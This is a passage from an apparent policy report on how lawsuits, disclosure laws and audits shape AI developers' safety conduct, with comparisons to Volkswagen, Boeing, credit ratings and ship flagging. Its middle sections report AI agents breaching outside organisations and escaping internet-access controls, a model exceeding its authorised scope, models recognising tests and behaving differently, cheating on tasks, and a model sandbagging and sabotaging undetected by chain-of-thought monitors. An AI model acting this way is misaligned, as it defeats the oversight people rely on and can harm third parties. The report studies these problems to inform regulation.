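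The ruling didn't establish fault, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and other developers can't tell what the case cost. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, though he also thought such lawsuits might destroy the industry (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

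OpenAI faces more of these cases than any other developer. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that OpenAI cut short safety testing of its GPT-4o model to launch it a day before a Google event. They also allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If the second allegation is true, it suggests that liability influences design, because copyright owners were already suing OpenAI when Adam was using ChatGPT.

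OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It argues that he misused the chatbot and broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm (Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). If courts accept this defence, developers will expect to pay much less in damages for such deaths.

Nobody has yet tested the defence at trial. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Of these, the case over Suzanne Adams's death matters most for the theory of selection, because she was not a customer. Her son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his delusions. In April a federal judge let a separate suit on the son's behalf continue alongside that case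 (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

### What the companies changed

| Company | What happened first | What the company then did |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 22 October 2024: Garcia sues | Within a day, announces suicide-prevention messages and stricter filters for minors |
| Character.AI | 9 December 2024: two Texas families sue | 12 December: announces a separate model for teenagers |
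| Character.AI | September and October 2025: more families sue, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands information, and California passes a law on companion chatbots | 29 October: announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |
| OpenAI | 26 August 2025: the Raines sue | Same day, publishes a list of planned safeguards; 29 September: launches parental controls |
| Meta | 14 August 2025: Reuters publishes Meta's internal rules for chatbots | 29 August: says its chatbots will stop discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers |

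Some of these changes came too quickly to be a response to the lawsuit alone. OpenAI could hardly have planned a set of safeguards on the day the Raines sued, although the lawsuit may have determined when the company announced them.

Meta is the nearest thing to a comparison. It changed its chatbots about as fast as the other companies did, but after a news story rather than a lawsuit over a death. However, a senator opened an investigation the day after the story appeared, and Meta was already fighting many lawsuits over its social networks. Publicity can evidently produce quick changes, but Meta's case doesn't show how a company facing no legal threat would respond to it.

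The evidence that law mattered is better for Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. The company had kept its teenage users through a year of terrible publicity from Garcia's suit. It imposed the ban when lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a new state law came within two months of one another, and it cited questions from regulators, as well as news reports, in explaining the decision. The ban was also fairly cheap, because under-18s made up less than a tenth of users, according to the company's chief executive.

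Customers sometimes pushed the other way. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, many users missed the older model's warmth and protested. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Plaintiffs blame GPT-4o for agreeing too readily with users, even delusional or suicidal ones. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month the California court coordinated the twelve cases. Fear of damages may have contributed to the removal, but OpenAI said hardly anyone still chose the model, so keeping it had also become less profitable.

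Safeguards can also weaken after a company announces them. Thubron reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but relaxed some mental health restrictions a month later. Adults got less protection than teenagers throughout. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* describes a lawsuit over a 40-year-old man's death in November 2025, more than two months after OpenAI announced its safeguards.

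It isn't clear how well the new protections work even for teenagers. ThePrint describes controls that alert parents if ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be in distress. At launch, these alerts reached only parents who had linked their accounts to their child's. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, say that 23 days before he died in April 2026, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that nobody warned them (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). No court has yet examined their claims.

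On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state that sues over deceptive claims usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, so it has a better chance of winning than a bereaved family. But a company can address such a complaint by toning down its advertising without changing the chatbot.

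### Safety documents

The effect of the disclosure laws described earlier is harder to see, because they mostly required what leading developers already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Several developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks since 2023, and some added sections on manipulation and misaligned models in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so the existence of a framework does not show that the law changed a developer's conduct.

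The timing of some documents is better evidence. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, days before the law took effect, although it already had a voluntary policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. OpenAI explained how its practices match the EU's code of practice just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The laws probably prompted these updates, since it is unlikely that so many companies made them near the deadlines by coincidence.

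Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the final text, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that Chinese companies had not signed either. The Commission has warned that it will check developers more strictly if they refuse to sign.

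The code also requires signatories to have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models if they can find qualified assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that developers largely set the terms of such evaluations and decide who gets access to the next model, so an assessor has a reason to soften its criticism.

No government has published a company-by-company review of compliance. The closest substitute is the AI Safety Index, in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026.

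| Company | Overall grade | Signed the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | No |
| xAI | F | Safety chapter only |
| Mistral | F | Yes |

Of three Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D− and DeepSeek an F. The institute wants stricter control of AI, so it is not a neutral judge, but its grades give little sign that signing the code makes a developer safer. Meta, which refused to sign, scored higher than Mistral, which signed. This doesn't prove that Mistral broke its promise, because the index relies largely on public information, and signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish them in full.

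The experts found that the published frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical limits on risk, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. Outsiders know even less about models that developers use internally before release. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that developers have wide discretion over what the summary contains.

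### The first alleged violation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. The company's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with that rating, and the Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It admitted that its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

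Since 2026, SB 53 has let the state fine a developer that ignores its own framework, whereas critics could previously only complain. But the company in this dispute wrote the rule it allegedly broke and could rewrite it to avoid another one over its next model.

A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defended the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It also concluded that California needed better ways to evaluate models and had to ensure that developers reported enough about serious incidents. One contributor to the report has since joined Anthropic and another has joined OpenAI.

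### Weaker promises to pause

While developers' paperwork was improving, their most expensive promises were getting weaker. Anthropic had pledged not to train more dangerous models unless it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced this with a much narrower pledge that applies only if the company has a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if only careful developers stopped, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

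That argument may be right, but the theory of selection also predicts it. No law compensated Anthropic for keeping the pledge or bound its rivals to a similar one.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such pledges, and that some companies made their commitments depend on what competitors do. Competition seems enough to explain these changes. SB 53 could have encouraged them by making strict promises riskier to break, but the dates don't support that explanation well, because OpenAI had already said in April 2025, five months before California passed the law, that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

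### The pauses of 2026

Within months, however, the same companies did pause. The main events were as follows:

- From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July.
- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.
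- On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August.
- On 31 August, Anthropic said it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused riskier training environments for several weeks.
- On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around controls on its internet access. By 25 September the company had paused the remaining training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other work in which they used tools.
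- On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

SB 53's fines can't explain these decisions. If a two-week pause delays a release by two weeks, the developer in the running example loses about $38 million in profit, far more than California's largest fine for a violation. Developers might fear damages and criminal charges more. But Senators Hawley and Murphy introduced their bill on hacking by AI agents only in October, presumably because they doubted that existing law covered it. The eight states also sued after the pauses. The states mention the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

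It is more informative that both companies stopped the kinds of testing or training in which they had lost control of their models, but kept selling to customers. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between two of its pauses. A company that mainly feared lawsuits from customers would have been slower to release a powerful new model. It seems more likely that managers had found that their security didn't work and wanted to fix it before the next accident.

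Law may still have had some influence. The FTC was already investigating AI companies over the summer, according to later press reports, and a senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in early September. Legal exposure is a more plausible motive for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI's own tests had shown that the model exceeded its authority, and those results would have been damaging evidence in court if OpenAI had sold it. But the results would have been equally damaging in the press, and business customers wouldn't want such an agent on their networks.

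Because the two leading developers were in trouble at the same time, each also lost less by pausing than it would have if the other had been training at full speed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. An expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead.

The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release in June, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The Fable 5 order is the clearest example of law changing a frontier developer's conduct, but it doesn't show that law rewarded safety, because Anthropic had added safeguards to the model before releasing it.

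### Why some safe traits moved and others didn't

Law has most visibly strengthened two traits, the protection of minors and the documentation of risks. Neither costs much, so c in the payoff condition is small. Teenagers bring in a small part of most developers' revenue, and a framework takes a few specialists some months to write. The value of q is unusually large, because outsiders can see whether a company has an age limit or has published a document. When a chatbot harms a child, the family also has a strong reason to sue and a record of the conversations to use as evidence.

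Holding back a dangerous model costs far more, and nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. There is no good evidence so far that law has made developers more willing to hold back such models, or better at containing agents during training. Law also hasn't visibly made them more careful about harm to people who don't use their products, although the suit over Suzanne Adams's death could change that.

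The strongest rules are very new. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models only four months ago, and Illinois's audits won't begin until 2028. The lawsuits in California may show sooner whether law has changed developers' conduct, because plaintiffs can demand internal messages about why OpenAI added or removed particular safeguards.

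## Do these rules reward safety, or only passing the test?

An inspector can easily check an age limit or a published framework, but can't see whether a model would help an attacker next year. A rule can reward only what somebody measures, so it favours every product that scores well. Some of those products may be unsafe and have passed by luck or because their makers prepared them for the test.

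### What an imperfect test lets through

Suppose developers submit 100 models for approval and 20 of them are unsafe. All 80 safe models pass. The test catches 90 per cent of the unsafe ones, so its false-pass rate is 10 per cent and two unsafe models pass. Of the 82 approved models, 2.4 per cent are unsafe, compared with 20 per cent of those submitted.

Now suppose some developers train their unsafe models to do well on the test without making them any safer, and these models pass 90 per cent of the time.

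| Unsafe models built for the test | Unsafe models approved | Unsafe share of approved models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 2 | 2.4% |
| 5 of 20 | 6 | 7.0% |
| 10 of 20 | 10 | 11.1% |
| 20 of 20 | 18 | 18.4% |

In the last row, a buyer learns almost nothing from approval. In general, if u is the unsafe share of submitted models and f is their average false-pass rate, the unsafe share of approved models is uf / (uf + 1 − u).

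Preparing for the test can also be more profitable than safety. In the running example, safety costs $150 million. If preparation costs $10 million and works nine times in ten, it is the better choice whenever approval is worth less than $1.4 billion in profit, because the expected loss from failing is then less than the $140 million saved. If preparation works 99 times in 100, that threshold rises to $14 billion. Resubmission also makes passing more likely. A developer with a 90 per cent chance of passing each attempt has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts.

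### Traits that stay hidden during the test

Hendrycks argues that tests can favour deceptive systems even if no developer intends it. Testers discard models that misbehave during the test and keep the rest, including any that misbehave only at other times. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 unsafe models behave well in every test, and that each round of testing removes 90 per cent of the others. These 10 models make up 1 per cent of the unsafe models at first, 9 per cent after one round, 50 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. Testing still helps a lot, because only about 11 unsafe models remain. But testers can't detect 10 of them, and developers may copy those models because they passed.

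Hendrycks compares this to human societies, which have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of either. People with these tendencies often restrain themselves when they expect punishment, so the tendencies survive.

Hendrycks's argument assumes that the system has some harmful tendency, that it can tell a test from real use and hide that tendency during tests, and that testers see only its behaviour. He suggests that testers also inspect the system's internal workings, but warns that a system could mislead them if it falsely believed its own intentions were good. In 2023, he called it "conceivable" that an AI agent could learn to detect tests.

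### Cars, aircraft and mortgage bonds

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software recognised a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reports that roughly 482,000 cars in the United States were affected.

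The official checks on cars already in use missed the deception. Manufacturers ran most of these checks, and the EPA's own laboratory tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive two Volkswagens and a BMW on ordinary roads with portable instruments. The Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. These results led the EPA and California's air regulator, CARB, to investigate, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts. By then the company had been selling the cars for about seven years. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to a $2.8 billion fine.

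Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification partly because the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the checking. During development Boeing gave more power to MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down, and key officials didn't learn of the change. Faulty readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS before crashes in October 2018 and March 2019, which together killed 346 people. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report cites an internal survey in which 39 per cent of the responding Boeing employees who did checks for the agency perceived potential undue pressure.

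Credit-rating agencies were outside firms, but they earned their fees from the banks whose securities they rated. Regulators made a high rating more valuable by letting banks hold less capital against top-rated securities. Banks could also run the agencies' models and adjust a bundle of mortgages until it just earned a triple-A rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. A fall in house prices that few people had expected explains part of this. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

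### An audit reform that worked

Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, to test whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit from a firm they hire and pay. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

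The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

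Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people alone. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because they faced the harshest penalties, which could include losing their electricity.

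Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of the four changes, and they argue that each depends on the others. For example, higher pay would do little without repeat readings, because a plant could still bribe its auditor. The state regulator took part in the study from the start, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, and in 2015 it began assigning auditors at random.

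Gujarat's reform would be harder to apply to AI. The state had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, while few organizations can test a frontier model. Pollution is also easier to measure. Engineers can expose a lying auditor by repeating the readings. But if an AI model detects that it is being tested and behaves well, even an honest second auditor who runs the same test will get the same misleading result.

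### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

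A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledged this in June 2026 in the system card for Mythos 5, its report on the model's abilities and safety tests. For the later Mythos 5.2, the company examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated audit, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

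Other evidence suggests that some models behave better when they recognise a test. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness inside Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to the system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls these results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so its good results on other tasks may partly reflect skill at spotting traps.

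OpenAI found the opposite pattern in a study published on 3 November. Its researchers compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases, compared with 5 to 24 per cent of real ones. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly identified the test as one about respecting warnings, but 23 per cent when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly.

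These results support Hendrycks's assumption that a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, but they don't show that models are hiding a settled harmful aim. In OpenAI's study, the models seem to have been guessing what the examiner wanted. This is still a serious problem for a regulator, because a model could pass or fail depending on how well it guesses, regardless of whether it is safe in ordinary use.

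Developers also try to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it produces as it works through a task. This method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra has more control over that text than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from such instructed tests, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. It also concludes that auditors need other methods. One is to watch only what the model does, and Forkast reports that Astra is easier to monitor this way than its predecessor.

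The earlier example assumed a fixed false-pass rate, but a real test's rate may rise as models improve. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a test which seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Regulators could also make the problem worse by marking models down for mentioning that they are being tested. Developers would then have a reason to train models not to mention it, and testers would lose a useful warning.

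### Designing rules that are harder to game

Volkswagen's case suggests testing products after release, in conditions their makers don't control. For AI, the closest equivalent is studying records of real use while protecting users' privacy. Replaying old conversations in a simulation works less well, because models can detect inconsistencies in the simulated responses. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, including models already on sale. The three state disclosure laws rely instead on developers' documents and, in Illinois, on audits. Only the General Services Administration's purchasing terms give US agencies a general right to test the models they buy.

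The incident reports that the EU and all three states require can show how good a test is. If models with high scores cause as many incidents as models with low scores, the test is a poor measure of safety. California's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the developer has to notice the incident and be willing to report it. Regulators also need reports of near misses, because catastrophes are too rare for regulators to learn much from counting them.

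Illinois's audit requirement and the EU's code of practice both let developers choose their auditors. California's new rules against compromising financial ties help, but an auditor will still want its client's business next year. A government could instead assign auditors, pay them from a common fund financed by developers' fees, and have someone else repeat part of their work. Developers also influence test design. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers advice on designing tests that the company hopes will inform future standards. Such advice may be good, but regulators should keep some tests secret from the companies being tested.

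Penalties should depend on harm as well as test scores. A developer gains much less from getting a dangerous model through a test if it must later pay for the harm the model causes. The EU's new product liability rules and ordinary American tort law both work this way, whereas the fines in the three state laws mostly punish procedural failures. Damages come too late for a catastrophe, but the European Commission can order a recall when it finds a serious risk, even if the model passed every test before release.

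## When do firms escape strict rules by going elsewhere?

A developer that dislikes a test can avoid it by moving its business to a country that doesn't require it. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage (arranging an activity so that a weaker rule applies to it). Whether firms do this depends on what leaving costs them and which activity the rule covers.

### The firm's four choices

When one country passes a strict safety rule and others don't, a developer that sells in all of them can make one safe version for everybody, or a safe version for the strict country and a cheaper one for the rest. It can also stop selling in the strict country, or move its production abroad.

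Let P be its yearly profit in the strict country. Let C be the yearly cost of making one safe version for every market, and D the cost of making two versions, including the safety work on one of them. The developer stays in the strict country if

P > the smaller of C and D

and if it stays, it sells the safe version everywhere when

C < D

In the running example, the developer has yearly sales of $40 billion, half of each sale is profit, and safety costs $150 million a year. If a fifth of its sales are in the strict country, P is $4 billion. Most safety work costs the same however many customers use the product, so suppose that making only the strict country's version safe costs $130 million. Maintaining a second version costs another $60 million, which makes D $190 million. Selling the safe version everywhere costs less than that, so the developer stays and does so. It would leave only if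 its yearly sales in the strict country fell below $300million, because the profit on them would then be less than the $150 million cost of safety.

Now suppose training the model abroad costs an extra $90 million a year. The table shows the developer's annual cost for each choice, in millions of dollars, under a rule about where companies train models and under a market-access condition, which applies to everything sold in a territory wherever it was made.

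| Choice | Rule on training in the country | Rule on selling in the country |
|---|---|---|
| One safe version | 150 | 150 |
| Two versions | No help | 190 |
| Stop selling there | No help | 4,000 |
| Train abroad | 90 | 240 |

A developer will move to escape a production rule whenever moving costs less than complying. It has no reason to move because of a market-access condition, since it would still have to comply in order to sell.

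Rules that cause delay are harder to spread to other countries. Waiting six weeks for test results costs this developer about $115 million in lost profit if it holds back the model worldwide, but only $23 million if it does so in the strict country alone. It would therefore sell the untested model everywhere else while it finishes the tests for the strict country.

### Two theories about where standards go

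The pessimistic theory is the race to the bottom. In 1933 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described how American states had loosened their company laws to attract businesses, in a race "not of diligence but of laxity". The theory holds only if firms move to places with weaker rules, or credibly threaten to, and governments then weaken their own rules to keep them.

In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel argued that trade can instead pull standards up. He called this the California effect, after the state's car emission rules. Exporters who have already paid to meet a rich market's standard may want their own government to adopt it, because that would burden competitors who sell only at home. In *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, Vogel and Kagan present this as a challenge to critics of globalization. They claim in the abstract that virtually all scholars who have examined the race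 to the bottom dispute it, which seems too strong given some of the evidence below.

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, explains how the European Union can set standards for the world without persuading any other government. The law professor Anu Bradford gives five conditions:

1. The market is so large that firms won't give it up.
2. Its officials have the skill and legal power to enforce the rules.
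3. Its politicians want strict rules.
4. The rules target something that can't easily leave. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can move.
5. Firms find it too difficult or expensive to make different versions for different markets, which she calls non-divisibility.

The first and fifth conditions are the two inequalities above in words. Bradford also argues that other governments can do little to stop the effect. But market size can change. By 2017 China's car market was larger than those of Europe and the United States, according to ICCT (2017), a research group on clean transport.

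### Car emissions

In 1967, Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new cars but made an exception for California, which already had its own. California needs a waiver from the EPA for each new rule and has received more than 100. Other states may adopt its standards if they copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia have adopted at least some of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). Together with California, they accounted for 39.7 per cent of new cars and light trucks in 2023.

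Carmakers kept selling in California, but for years they made "California cars" for that state and dirtier "49-state cars" for the rest of the country. Bradford's fifth condition was therefore not met at first, and the standards spread largely because other governments copied them. Vogel writes that German manufacturers, which already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in America, accepted stricter European rules in the 1980s, while French and Italian makers of small cars resisted.

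Later studies give his theory some support. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* found evidence that developing countries that export cars and parts to stricter markets tend to have stricter standards at home. Greenhill and co-authors found that a country's labour rights were more closely linked to which countries it traded with than to how much it traded. By the same logic, exporting to a lax market won't raise standards. Both findings are correlations, and governments that already care about pollution or workers may also trade more with countries like themselves.

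California's influence may also be narrower than the term "California effect" suggests. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) studied the overall pollution-control costs that US states' rules imposed on industry from 1977 to 1994, and found "at best a minor role for California". The theory should predict this, because a state's rules for its own factories don't control access to a market that outsiders need.

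The main threat to California's car standards has come from the federal government. In May 2025 Congress disapproved three of the waivers that allow them, and in June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more to review (Holland & Knight, 2026). The EPA complained that one of the rules had pushed electric vehicles "across the nation", so even an opponent of the rules thinks they have an effect outside California. A federal judge called the EPA's tactic "gamesmanship" (Inside Climate News, *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards*) and temporarily blocked the move (DieselNet, *US judge blocks EPA effort to repeal California emission waivers*, 2026).

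### Ships and ports

Every merchant ship must fly a country's flag, and that country's law governs its safety, labour and environmental standards. Some countries sell their flag to owners with no other connection to them. *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) reports that ships under these flags of convenience made up 30.4 per cent of the world's shipping capacity in 1980 and 55.1 per cent in 2019. Under a broader definition of flags of convenience, the share for container ships rose from 19.6 to 82.3 per cent.

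Greece owns more shipping capacity than any other country, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, compared with about 5,400 under Liberia's (ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*). At the start of 2026, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together had about 45 per cent of world capacity on their registers, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026).

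Vuillemey followed 1,715 large ships through their lives and found signs that owners chose flags of convenience to avoid rules and lawsuits, not only for low taxes. Owners were more likely to switch to these flags when freight rates were low and they most needed to cut costs. About 90 per cent of registered owners in 2020 were companies with a single ship, an arrangement that protects the rest of a fleet if one ship causes a disaster. Ships were also more likely to move to a new owning company in the three months after port inspectors detained them.

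Owners can move a ship's registration to another country with some paperwork, but a ship serving Rotterdam must still dock there. In 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground and spilled its oil on the French coast. Four years later, 14 European governments signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which each agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships in its ports. The Paris MoU estimated that this would cover 85 to 95 per cent of the ships visiting the region. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it, whatever flag it flies, and ban repeat offenders.

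The members also publish a white, grey and black list of flags based on how often inspectors detain their ships. A white-list flag can help a ship qualify for fewer inspections, so a registry that tolerates bad ships makes its flag less valuable to all its customers. The figures below, from Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), cover 2023 to 2025.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
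|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The standards of the largest flags of convenience are now much closer to Norway's than to Cameroon's. DeSombre (2006), in *Flagging Standards*, calls the result a race to the middle. Open registries raised their standards under pressure from ports and trade unions, while traditional maritime countries lowered theirs somewhat by creating cheaper second registries.

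Inspections also seem to improve individual ships. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) found 63 per cent fewer deficiencies at the next inspection, using Swedish data on 874 repeat inspections. Some of that drop may be chance, since a ship inspected on a bad day will probably do better next time. Across the region, inspectors detained ships in 9.1 per cent of inspections in 1999 (Paris MoU's *Annual Report 1999*), 2.94 per cent in 2020 and 4.18 per cent in 2025. The 1999 and 2025 rates aren't strictly comparable, because inspectors now choose ships differently.

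Port inspections can't catch ships that avoid the ports. Tankers carrying Russian oil pass through European waters without stopping, many of them old and some under false flags. Since late 2024, European forces have boarded or tried to board 18 of them. The number of falsely flagged ships in this fleet fell from 138 to 48 in the year to July 2026, according to PISM's *The results and limits of European states' interventions against the Russian shadow* (2026), but many had only switched to genuine flags with weak standards. After Sweden detained several ships, tanker traffic grew near the German coast, where enforcement was looser. Worldwide, the official list of falsely flagged vessels grew from 470 at the end of 2025 to 580 by mid-2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026).

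### Bank capital

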